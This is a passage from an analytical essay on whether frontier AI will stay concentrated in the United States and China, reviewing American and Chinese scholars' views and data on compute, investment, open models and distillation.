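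The balance between the two countries is lopsided, however, and may not be stable. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony that Brookings published in April 2026, put China's top models "several months or more" behind the American frontier and found Chinese laboratories short of compute and capital. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend over $53 billion in three years, about 8 percent of what the biggest American companies together will spend this year. The gap is very large, even though this compares one company with several.

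If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of several months could grow. Segal raises this possibility when he discusses whether middle powers can catch up, and the same mechanism could leave China behind. Kahl's bipolarity would then be a stage on the way to American primacy. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to believe that better models cannot quickly make up for weakness in factories, robots and electricity supply. That is plausible over a few years, since a power station takes years to build however good the software is, but less certain over a few decades.

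### Adoption instead of invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the usual comparisons of models and laboratories reveal too little about national power. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he describes the AI race as a marathon that lasts for decades, in which each country tries to spread AI through its economy. He contrasts this with the view of many people in US national security, who see a sprint to artificial general intelligence that will end within a few years.

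His theory begins with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. These technologies raise productivity only slowly, because firms have to retrain workers, reorganise production and wait for complementary inventions. Over decades, though, the gains can make one economy grow faster than its rivals, and economic growth supports military and diplomatic power. So the country that spreads the technology most widely gains most, even if another country invented it.

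The main alternative is the theory of leading sectors, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner as saying that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." Ding tests the two theories against past industrial revolutions. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarises his cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised production through many industries and pulled ahead. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where firms used computers more widely.

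In South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview, Ding uses electricity to show how slowly a technology can spread. He says American productivity rose only four decades after the first electric dynamo. He suggests judging a country by whether ideas from its best laboratories reach small and medium-sized firms in places such as Iowa or Qinghai, an inland Chinese province. A country that invents well but spreads its inventions badly has what Ding, quoted in ChinaTalk, calls a "diffusion deficit", and is less likely to sustain its rise than people would expect from its laboratories.

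Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China has such a deficit, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. In CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, he finds that more American than Chinese training institutions meet a basic standard of quality, and argues that the United States should therefore concentrate on "running fast" rather than on restricting China. He agrees with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that slow adoption is the bottleneck, but thinks the administration's other policies have done much more damage to the country's ability to spread AI.

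Others accept Ding's measure but reach the opposite conclusion. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may be years ahead in deployment, citing Chinese use of AI in manufacturing, ports, power grids and hospitals. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan writes that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and integration into physical products, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because Beijing wants them to. He recommends US support for open models and worries that investment in data centres is drawing the American economy into "a giant, risky bet on AGI."

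These accounts may describe different parts of the Chinese economy. The state can order a port or a public hospital to install AI, but it cannot so easily give a small machine shop an engineer who knows how to use it. China could therefore be ahead in ports and behind in the small firms that matter most to Ding. Comparing AI use in similar small firms in both countries would provide better evidence than counting training institutions or citing large projects.

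In Senate testimony, Ding (2023) said that his theory applies especially to economic competition and less to other ways AI could affect national security. A model that can find weaknesses in an enemy's power grid matters long before farms and factories adopt it. For that kind of capability, a country's distance from the frontier may matter more than how quickly it adopts AI.

The theory also explains national power rather than rules. It gives countries without a frontier laboratory a way to grow richer, but a country that put AI into every firm by renting all of it from one foreign supplier would also become more dependent.

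### Companies as powers of their own

Segal agrees that the United States and China dominate AI, but also treats the leading laboratories as geopolitical actors. He quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI may exceed the military research and development budgets of nearly every country. The laboratories also understand their systems better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared.

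Control over access gives these companies direct power over weaker states. Segal suggests that a company could withhold data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. A small country planning a tax on digital services, for example, might back down after a warning from a single supplier, even if the US government had not intervened. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who calls the companies' control of digital space "a form of sovereignty".

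Segal's main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while the US military was using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, which could retaliate but still needed Claude. Segal concludes that the United States has no stable balance between AI firms and the state. In China, by contrast, the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it, even where their interests diverge.

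The argument therefore applies mainly to one of the two powers, and even there the government has more power than the companies. No laboratory has a power over the Commerce Department comparable to the department's June 2026 ban affecting Anthropic. Companies also need permits, courts and electricity. But the government may still rely on a company's engineers to explain what a model can do and how to test it. Companies may therefore write much of the detail, while Washington keeps the power to stop a release. A joint US-China agreement on safety tests would face the same problem, since the laboratories hold much of the knowledge needed to design the tests.

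### Countries outside the contest

J.P. Singh, who studies technology policy at George Mason University, thinks the focus on two rivals hides cooperation among everyone else. In *Global cooperation on AI governance under way*, Singh (2026) reports on his team's study of national AI strategies, which more than 70 countries have published since 2016. The team used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together into topics and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. Countries whose strategies cover similar topics form clusters.

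EU countries cluster around balancing economic competitiveness with ethical and social concerns. Latin American countries cluster around building on their existing digital infrastructure, and Spain appears in both clusters. The World Bank's approach resembles those of many developing countries. The United States and China do not cluster with any other state, and their strategies focus mainly on dominance, research and scientific expertise.

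Singh takes this as evidence that countries learn from one another without waiting for the two powers. He also cites India Stack, a system for digital identity and payments that many developing countries are copying. His results seem to conflict with Wong and Fedasiuk's account of Chinese rules spreading, but both could be right, since a government might publish a strategy that resembles its neighbour's and still use Chinese technical standards in its data centre.

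That possibility also shows the limits of strategy documents as evidence. Similar wording may mean that one government learned from another, or that both face the same problems or hired the same advisers. Countries that share a wish for ethical AI can still lack the chips to build it. Singh's evidence shows more clearly that few countries imitate the two powers than that other countries can manage without them. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, takes a middle position based on India and the United Arab Emirates, arguing that most nations cannot achieve complete AI sovereignty but need not depend on the United States or China.

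Vashistha, a computer scientist at Cornell, accepts much more of the two-power picture but objects to its consequences. According to Newsroom America, his essay cites International Energy Agency estimates that the two countries accounted for about 70 percent of the electricity that data centres used in 2024. It also cites Carnegie's count of more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, three-quarters of whom had employers in the United States or China. The electricity figure includes ordinary data centres as well as those for AI, so it is a looser measure of AI power than the compute figures.

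Vashistha is concerned that as schools, hospitals and government offices around the world start to use AI, people elsewhere decide which languages a frontier model supports, whose values it reflects and which safety standards it must meet. A model that works well in English may serve a clinic badly if the patients speak a language that barely appears in the training data. He argues that the billions of people outside the US and China deserve a say in what AI is for and how it is governed.

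A country can deserve a say without having the means to get one, as a sceptic could point out. This does not answer the moral complaint, and it is less true of large groups of buyers than of single countries. A company may ignore one ministry that asks it to support a small language, but it would find it harder to ignore twenty ministries that make that support a condition of purchase.

Other critics think talk of a race helps create the world it describes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing the race stem from China's 2017 AI plan, and argues that the race story distorts policy debates in both countries and undermines cooperation. It quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks, who asks "who and what agendas does rivalry serve?" That is a fair question to ask companies that seek lighter regulation. But a claim can be true even if someone benefits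 from it, and the concentration of chips and data centres is real.

### Which premises they accept

The foreign policy experts in CFR's survey split almost evenly over whether frontier AI will remain concentrated, but most of the scholars in this section accept that it is concentrated now. They disagree much more about whether that concentration gives the US and Chinese governments control of the rules. The table shows what each position implies for the three premises, including some implications that its supporters do not spell out.

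| Position | Capability stays in two countries | Others cannot avoid dependence | The two powers turn their lead into rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| American primacy (Wong and Fedasiuk) | Accepts today's concentration; wants the United States further ahead | Largely accepts; fears dependence on China | Accepts as a danger, but sees Europe as a rival rule-maker |
| Lopsided rivalry (Kahl) | Accepts, with each country leading in different areas | Accepts in part, since buyers can mix suppliers | Accepts in part, with each power shaping standards where it leads |
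| Adoption over invention (Ding) | Treats the frontier as a poor measure of power | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Companies as powers (Segal) | Accepts for now; uncertain about the future | Largely accepts; doubts that middle powers can catch up | Doubts, because companies may set standards first |
| Cooperation elsewhere (Singh) | Does not dispute | Denies that others must simply be left behind | Denies, because other countries learn from one another |
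| A say for everyone else (Vashistha) | Accepts as a description of the present | Largely accepts | Accepts that decisions are made elsewhere, and objects to it |

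## How Chinese scholars respond

Yan Xuetong's forecast of US-China bipolarity contradicts his government's official position. China favours a multipolar world in which no country dominates, with the United Nations at the centre of global governance. It applies the same principles to AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing published in October 2023, states that every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or strength. It also supports talks within the UN on an international body to govern AI.

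Wang and Zhang (2025), two Peking University scholars, defend this policy in *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* ("China's vision for global AI governance"). They argue that a few developed countries hold most of the technology, computing power, talent and standards, which leaves the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) at growing risk of dependence. They endorse Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 to treat AI as a global public good, an idea Xue Lan and Chen Ying have also written about. The phrase "a few developed countries" leaves out China, which calls itself a developing country but has the second-largest share of the world's AI compute.

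Beijing has a practical reason to avoid the bipolar label, because being seen as one of two dominant powers would weaken its claim to speak for developing countries. Premier Wen Jiabao told President Obama in 2009 that China disagreed with the idea of a "G2". Donald Trump revived the term in October 2025, shortly before he met Xi Jinping.

### A bipolar phase before multipolarity

*Inflection Point 2025*, the annual outlook of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (An, Da and colleagues, 2025), opens with an essay by An Gang, whose view falls between Yan's and the government's. He writes that the unipolar world has ended and a multipolar one is emerging, though many people expect a transitional phase with "bipolar" characteristics first. He describes the United States and China as the "dual core" of a new industrial revolution. He therefore accepts something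 like Yan's distribution of power, at least for a time, but rejects the idea that the two countries should govern the world together.

An does not say how long the phase would last or what would end it, but his account of AI suggests it could last a long time. He reports an expectation that artificial general intelligence may arrive within five to ten years, compares the race to a 100-metre sprint, and thinks the winners will become the dominant providers of products, services and values. It is hard to see how a third or fourth power would catch up after that. His evidence for multipolarity comes mostly from outside AI: countries that hedge between the two powers, and Western governments that want more independence from Washington. World politics could become multipolar in this sense while frontier AI stayed in two countries.

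### Symbiotic rivalry

Cai Cuihong (2025), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, asks in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the Thucydides trap?") whether AI makes conflict between the US and China more likely. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison uses "Thucydides trap" to mean the danger of conflict when a rising power frightens an established one, as Athens frightened Sparta. Cai thinks AI increases this danger in some ways and reduces it in others.

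AI makes it worse partly because a lead in models can spread into industry, finance and weapons within a few years, whereas earlier shifts of power took decades. The shift is also hard to observe. Cold War governments could count missiles, but satellites can't show what a rival's model can do, so each side tends to assume the worst. The leader fears losing its advantage soon, and the challenger fears being shut out for good. Neither side can treat the other's civilian progress as harmless, because software that reads medical scans can be adapted to pick out military targets.

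Cai finds three ties that pull the other way:

- **Supply chains.** The leading chips depend on American designs, Dutch machines and factories in Taiwan and South Korea, while China refines rare earths, packages chips and offers an enormous market. A country that breaks the chain also damages its own industry.
- **Shared risks.** A cyberattack or an AI system that escapes control can do harm across borders, so neither power can make itself safe alone. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in 2023.
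- **Technical communities.** Researchers who share code, tests and conferences know roughly what the other side can do, which gives their governments less reason to imagine the worst.

She calls the result "symbiotic rivalry", a phrase she notes The Economist had used for Niall Ferguson's account of US-Chinese finance. She also concludes that no state or company can dominate every layer of AI, which gives the Netherlands, South Korea and others some leverage.

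Events in 2025 support her point about supply chains. The United States raised tariffs, and China restricted exports of rare earths and magnets that American manufacturers needed. Wang Congyue, in the Tsinghua outlook by An and colleagues, attributes the truce that autumn to both sides recognizing "mutually assured economic damage". But both governments have since tried to depend on each other less, China by making its own chips and the United States by looking for other sources of rare earths. Mutual dependence may therefore restrain them less in the next dispute.

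The technical communities look even more fragile. In July 2026, the US National Science Foundation announced that its grants would no longer pay for research with Chinese institutions on a restricted list. Engineers can still download each other's models, but joint projects and personal contact probably do more to correct false fears.

Cai's conclusion that conflict is not inevitable is also weaker than it sounds, because Allison agrees. Four of the 16 rivalries he studied between rising and established powers ended without war. Her explanation of what might keep the US-China rivalry from ending in war is more useful.

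### A new stage under Trump

Lu and Cai Yue (2025), two scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, are less confident that such ties will hold. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A new stage of the US-China AI contest under Trump 2.0"), they argue that the United States used to try to stay ahead and now tries to lock in the gap. They trace the change to Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1, which came close to the American frontier with far less compute. They reason that a country can rely on an ordinary lead while its rival is years behind, but needs barriers to keep its advantage once the rival has nearly caught up.

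Chinese scholars list the US barriers in detail. By late September 2025, the US export blacklist included 3,163 entities across all countries, and a new rule extended it to any company at least half owned by a listed firm. Washington had also restricted chips and visas and pressed allies to withhold equipment. American officials used to describe their controls as a small yard with a high fence, but Lu and Cai Yue describe them as a large yard with deep walls.

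Soon after they wrote, in November 2025, Washington suspended the ownership rule for a year, and in December Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Lu and Cai Yue had already considered a smaller relaxation, in which Nvidia could sell its weaker H20 in China if it gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue. They saw this as a way to take customers from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei while earning money for Washington. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave that reading some support in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. But if a ban and a sale both count as containment, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

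In the article, Lu and Cai Yue suggest a different approach to cooperation in each field: manage competition in basic research, work together on risks, trade complementary strengths in civilian uses, and, in security, concentrate on preventing crises. The two countries might, for example, agree on how to test a model's safety, or rule out certain uses of deepfakes and autonomous attacks. Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian, both at Tsinghua, have written about the official talks this would need. When officials are not talking, universities and companies can keep some contact going, as Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft Research did during Trump's first term.

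Lu and Cai Yue expect AI governance in the medium term to have many centres and little coordination. This differs from Yan's forecast, in which the two powers agree on norms between themselves, and it is not quite a world of two blocs either. They think the division would burden other countries with duplicated systems and pressure to choose a side. They cite a CSIS estimate that making chips locally would raise their cost by 35 to 65 percent. They suggest that cooperation between Washington and Beijing might recover in the long run, as accidents accumulate and both governments come to see the risks in the same way.

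### Four kinds of relationship

Lu and Cai Yue divide cooperation by field, but do not fully explain why some fields should be easier than others. Qi Haotian (2025), of Peking University, proposes an explanation in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"). Qi classifies relations over AI by how much damage a failure could do and how readily people can recognise the danger, for example by testing a system before they use it. A software fault is fairly easy to recognise. It is harder to recognise harm that builds up over years or comes from several systems interacting.

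Qi argues that a recognisable danger gives governments a common threat to plan against, which favours cooperation. An obscure one leaves each guessing about the other, which favours distance or conflict. The gravity of the risk then affects how intense the relationship becomes. The combinations produce four types:

| | Graver risk | Milder risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to recognise** | Joint control of dangers: AI and nuclear weapons | Joint development: a Chinese-German digital factory |
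| **Harder to recognise** | Arms race: autonomous weapons | Cautious separation: electricity for computing |

If an AI system misread a warning and helped start a nuclear war, both countries would suffer, and leaders can understand this without knowing how the system works. Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Qi calls this "negative cooperation" because the aim is to avoid a disaster rather than to build something together.

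**The digital factory.** Qi's example is a project in which Chinese and German partners share technical standards and use machine learning to improve production and predict equipment failures. He cites a Siemens plant in Nanjing. A wrong prediction might stop a production line, but engineers can find the cause and the damage stays inside the factory. The partners can therefore cooperate for profit, even though their governments disagree about much else.

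Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. They may behave unpredictably when they meet an enemy's systems, and tests will not reveal every failure. Each military also fears that the other will gain an advantage, so both keep building them.

Data centres raise demand for electricity gradually, and the effects spread through the whole grid. No government sees an immediate threat to its security, so each builds its own capacity and makes its own rules. Qi expects national approaches in such fields to diverge without much hostility.

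The framework suggests that the two-power order may exist for some uses of AI but not others. The joint version fits nuclear weapons, and the rival version fits autonomous weapons. In factories, a German company and its Chinese partners largely settle the terms themselves.

Qi also considers cases where governments disagree about how serious a risk is. He writes that China and the European Union take data security more seriously than the United States does. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data across the Atlantic, and a new one followed only after the United States strengthened its protections. Here too, the EU's large market gave it influence over American practice.

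But recognising a danger doesn't enable governments to check each other's promises. Xi and Biden could agree about nuclear weapons, yet neither country can easily inspect the software in the other's command centres. Military advantage may also explain the difference between the nuclear case and autonomous weapons better than how easily each danger is recognised. Governments have discussed the dangers of autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, so the risk is well known. Armies want these weapons because they may help win battles, but handing a nuclear decision to a machine offers little benefit.

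Qi chose typical cases, so they illustrate his theory more than they test it. A better test would follow one technology over time. He predicts that relations will change as a risk becomes easier to recognise, so better methods for testing autonomous weapons should lead to more cooperation on them. If armies kept racing anyway, that would be evidence against his theory.

### Subsidised AI for the countries in between

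Other Chinese scholars are more interested in winning customers than in limiting risks. *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay by Di Dongsheng that the newsletter Sinification translated into English, argues that third countries will decide the contest. Di, who teaches international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks the competition now depends mainly on chips and electricity, but that data and cash flow may matter most in the end. More than six billion people live outside the two countries, and he expects the AI systems that learn from their data and earn money from them to improve fastest.

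Di proposes a strategy that would exploit the feedback loop Winter-Levy and Leicht describe. He wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread its AI through these countries, "even at a loss if necessary". The products he lists include self-driving cars, household robots, and surgical and military systems. Chinese developers would also keep giving away open models. He compares this to Mao Zedong's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside, with developing countries as the countryside and American laboratories presumably as the cities.

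Giving models away does not by itself produce the data and cash that Di wants. A hospital in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers need not send the developer any patient data or money. China would gain more from products that stay connected to their makers, such as cars, robots and cloud services, but a cautious government might refuse them because they create dependence. Selling at a loss also uses up cash until prices rise, and customers who came for low prices may then leave.

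Di expects time to favour China because he thinks the United States has an AI bubble that will burst between 2026 and 2030. He argues that American companies are betting on a sudden leap to superintelligence, while Chinese ones earn money from specific tasks in mines, ports and workshops. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China, replies in her introduction to the translation that China may have its own bubble, although its economy tolerates falling profits better. Di also doubts that AI will ever make the leap to superintelligence. But models have improved very quickly since he wrote, and a country that bet on cheap, specialised tools could regret it if general systems became much better at the same jobs.

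### One market for rich countries and another for poor ones

Zheng Yongnian, a prominent Chinese political scientist, thinks the two powers could serve different customers instead of competing for the same ones. In a speech of 23 August, *中美如何走出经济失衡？* ("How can China and the US escape economic imbalance?"), Zheng (2026) says the world economy has been out of balance since the 2008 financial crisis. The usual advice is for Americans to produce more and the Chinese to consume more, but neither has happened on the scale needed. China's trade surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion last year. Zheng therefore looks for new demand in Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia, where people would buy more if they earned more.

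He therefore sees American AI companies working more with Japan, Europe and other rich economies, partly because the United States has lost much of the industry that could use AI. The summary published with his speech describes a division of labour in which closed, expensive American AI suits developed economies and open, cheap Chinese AI suits the Global South. If so, the two countries' products could complement each other, and exclusive chip alliances would be unlikely to succeed.

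Zheng adds that poor countries need income before they can become large markets for AI, a point that most of the American debate leaves out. He compares raising their incomes to the Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped Europe recover and gained customers for its own goods. On this view, roads, power stations and jobs may do more for Chinese AI exports than another price cut.

The division looks too neat. India has far lower incomes than Japan or Europe, but joined the US-led Pax Silica in February 2026. Airbnb, an American company, said in October 2025 that it relied heavily on Alibaba's open Qwen models for customer service. Kahl's account also implies that buyers in the same country will make different choices. Even if the division held, it would look much like the rival version of the two-power order, with income deciding who belongs to which bloc.

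### Reading work written under political limits

The Communist Party limits what scholars in China can publish by supervising universities and journals, and open criticism of its leaders can end a career. Tsinghua suspended the law professor Xu Zhangrun in 2019 and dismissed him in 2020 after he criticised Xi. The state also pays for much of the research, including the project behind Cai Cuihong's article. Governments elsewhere fund universities too, so state funding alone does not discredit her conclusions.

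These limits make agreement hard to interpret. Several scholars blame Washington for the rivalry and praise Beijing's restraint, but they may do so out of conviction, caution or both. Their disagreements are more informative. Yan expects bipolarity, although his government promotes multipolarity. An describes a race towards artificial general intelligence, while Di doubts that the race has a finish line. Cai Cuihong expects scientific exchange to calm the rivalry, but Lu and Cai Yue report that such exchange is shrinking. Scholars can evidently argue about where AI is going and how the two powers will behave, though perhaps much less about whether China's policies are to blame.

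The scholars' concessions also suggest that their work is analysis. Cai Cuihong acknowledges that other inventors cite American AI patents far more often than Chinese ones, and that private investment in American AI was almost 12 times China's in 2024. Zheng admits that China will need many years to become a consumer society. Qi offers a theory that future events could contradict.

The same texts also contain advocacy. Cai Cuihong ends with advice on how China should build its advantages. Lu and Cai Yue close by presenting Xi's Global Governance Initiative as proof of China's strength in setting norms, although nothing earlier in the article shows that other countries have adopted it. They also blame the Trump administration for a procurement rule of February 2024, when Biden was president. The error may be accidental, but it supports the article's argument about Trump, and neither the scholars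 nor the reviewers caught it.

Hao Min (2026), a law professor at China Foreign Affairs University, wrote *中国正引领构建AI全球新秩序* ("China is leading the building of a new global AI order") for the state-run Global Times. The commentary is advocacy throughout, contrasting American cuts to research with stable Chinese funding and mentioning no Chinese weakness. Hao reports that Qwen accounted for more than half of the world's open-model downloads by the end of 2025 and supports 20 African languages. These figures are evidence that Chinese models reach many users, but not that those users' governments accept Chinese leadership. The claim that China leads the new order also fits poorly with a policy that no country should dominate.

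Di is also an advocate, but he is franker than official statements, which present open models as a public good. He presents them as a way to capture markets. His advice shows that the same policy can serve both purposes, and other governments would be wise to assume this, although one scholar's view does not prove what the Chinese government intends. His evidence is uneven. He supports his account of Chinese industry with a visit to one robotics company, and he attributes China's strength in algorithms to an inborn ethnic talent for mathematics, citing little more than photographs of prizewinners.

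### Where the Chinese and American debates meet

Cai Cuihong's idea of a symbiotic rivalry closely resembles Kahl's idea of a lopsided one. Cai and Kahl both expect a long competition in which the two countries still have to cooperate on the worst dangers. Kahl and Di also agree that China can gain ground by selling cheaper technology. Di shares Jeffrey Ding's belief that everyday use matters more than spectacular inventions, but they disagree about which country is better at putting AI to everyday use. Di sees Chinese AI spreading through workshops and hospitals, while Ding thinks China spreads new technology badly.

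Writers in both countries tend to see their own country's measures as defensive. American supporters of export controls usually discuss how well the controls slow China down, and say less about how Beijing would see a lasting exclusion. Lu and Cai Yue describe Beijing's view at length, but give less attention to how Washington or Tokyo sees China's limits on rare earth exports.

The Chinese articles also contain little about the drawbacks of depending on China. Wong and Fedasiuk worry that Chinese rules on political content will spread along with Chinese equipment. Cai Cuihong lists content review among the features of China's system, but does not ask what an importing country might lose by copying it. Like Segal, she treats technology companies as political actors, but her examples are mostly American and she does not examine how far the Party directs Chinese companies, which a foreign buyer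 would want to know.

Little in either debate concerns what third countries might demand in return for their business. Di writes about them as territory to occupy before the Americans do. But if China is willing to sell at a loss, a government such as Indonesia's or Kenya's can ask for more than a low price. It could require that its data stay in the country, that local engineers learn to maintain the system, and that a second supplier be able to take over.

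## Will the most capable AI stay in two countries?

The two-power scenario requires the United States and China to remain the only countries that can build frontier AI. People in nearly 150 countries already use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but two countries control most of the infrastructure behind it.

### An American lead, with China second

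Customs records give the clearest picture of where AI compute goes, because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips and Epoch AI can trace shipments from there to the countries that import them. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) uses these records to report an American share of 72 percent since 2022. The share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (Yam News, 2026). China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many were weaker models, partly because of export controls.

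*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, reprints a broader count from Epoch AI's database, which covers AI models of every quality up to 2025. The table also includes Stanford HAI's count of notable models and Carnegie's count of authors at the NeurIPS conference.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips delivered since 2022 (Bogaart and colleagues) | 72% | 10% | 18% |
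| Notable models released in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| AI models of all kinds up to 2025 (MUFG) | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 (Carnegie) | about 75% with China | about 75% with the US | about 25% |

The rest of the world built a third of all models but only a tenth of the notable ones. It built none of the five models that scored highest with the testing firm Artificial Analysis when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, Kimi had 55, and the next three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had 53 each.

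Investment is the most lopsided measure. In Stanford's figures for 2025, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States, according to the data site *US vs China*, and $12.4 billion in China, according to Futurism. The ratio was 23 to 1, up from almost 12 to 1 a year earlier. These figures leave out state money, so they probably understate China's effort. But the gap between individual companies is also large. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than Alibaba plans to spend in three years, according to Brookings. China has only three of the 60 largest AI data centres that companies were running or building in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

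American and Chinese models are much closer in performance than the two countries are in the resources they put into AI. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in Arena scores, which come from users who compare two models' answers. In November the technology analyst Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated that the United States was six to nine months ahead and had about seven times China's compute.

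Researchers are harder to count by country because they move. Wang thinks American salaries and compute still attract many of them from China, but *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the flow of experts to the United States is slowing to a trickle. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examines almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It compares how often researchers in each pair of countries worked together with how often they would have by chance, given each country's output.

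The United States and China had a similar number of international collaborations, but the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17. Over two decades, collaboration between them fell further below the expected level. Britain and Germany, the next most productive countries, moved towards the United States and away from China. India, South Korea, Singapore, Poland and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States, while France, Canada, Japan and others drew closer to both. The collaboration data end in 2021, before the present boom, so they are better evidence of long-standing habits than of what laboratories do today.

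### What keeps capability concentrated

An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new computing capacity grows about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a country that buys the same amount of compute every year would see its share of new capacity fall to 40 percent of its original level after one year and to about 6 percent after three.

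China has money but cannot freely buy the best chips. Chinese practitioners said Huawei's processors were roughly two generations behind the international leaders, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of Shanghai's annual AI conference.

Electricity may matter as much as chips. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), reports that in April 2026 OpenAI paused a project in north-east England, where industrial electricity cost about four times as much as in the United States or Finland and a grid connection could take three to eight years. The Dutch company Nebius is building a data centre in Finland with room for 60,000 chips. Cheap power can therefore bring data centres to new countries, but it does not give them a laboratory that can train a frontier model.

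The strongest reason to expect more concentration is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and more automated researchers at once. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

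If those numbers are right and nothing leaks, the Chinese laboratory would fall behind by almost half a month every month. A lag of three months would grow to nearly nine within a year. A country with no large laboratory would fall behind even faster.

Customers add to the advantage by funding more compute, as Winter-Levy and Leicht argue, and perhaps by supplying training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could train their models directly on user feedback, most of which developers who give their models away do not see.

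### What spreads it

The lag among publicly released models has so far not grown as much as the compute gap would lead us to expect. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months in October 2025 and about four in early 2026. Nearly all the leading open models then were Chinese, so Chinese developers have somehow made up for having fewer chips, at least until now.

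A given level of AI capability gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before, and that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Followers benefit most because they can learn which methods worked without paying for the ones that failed. But cheaper training also lets the leaders do more with their much larger supply of chips, so it helps others match earlier frontier models more than current ones.

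Open weights help their makers as well as their users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March 2026, outside developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong thinks this open system lets China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of compute.

American critics give more weight to distillation. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025 because each release follows a few months of copying from the latest American model. It says that without distillation, the American lead might be far larger than seven months. Anthropic, which competes with the companies these measures would hurt, also wants the government to disrupt distillation and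 tighten chip controls.

A steady lag is weak evidence that Chinese developers keep up through distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. Published research, engineers changing jobs and companies timing their launches to respond to rivals could produce the same pattern. Chinese developers could also query American models in 2024, yet DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind at its release that December, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Something besides access to American outputs must have changed in the following year. Distillation probably helps, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

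If distillation is the main cause, American laboratories could widen the gap by hiding more of their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts, but this might not have the effect Washington wants. In an interview on Fudan University's website, Cai Cuihong argues that more American pressure would shift China from trying to catch up with closed American models to competing through a global ecosystem of open models. She concedes that Chinese models still trail the best American ones.

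### How far open models trail

The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an Artificial Analysis index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

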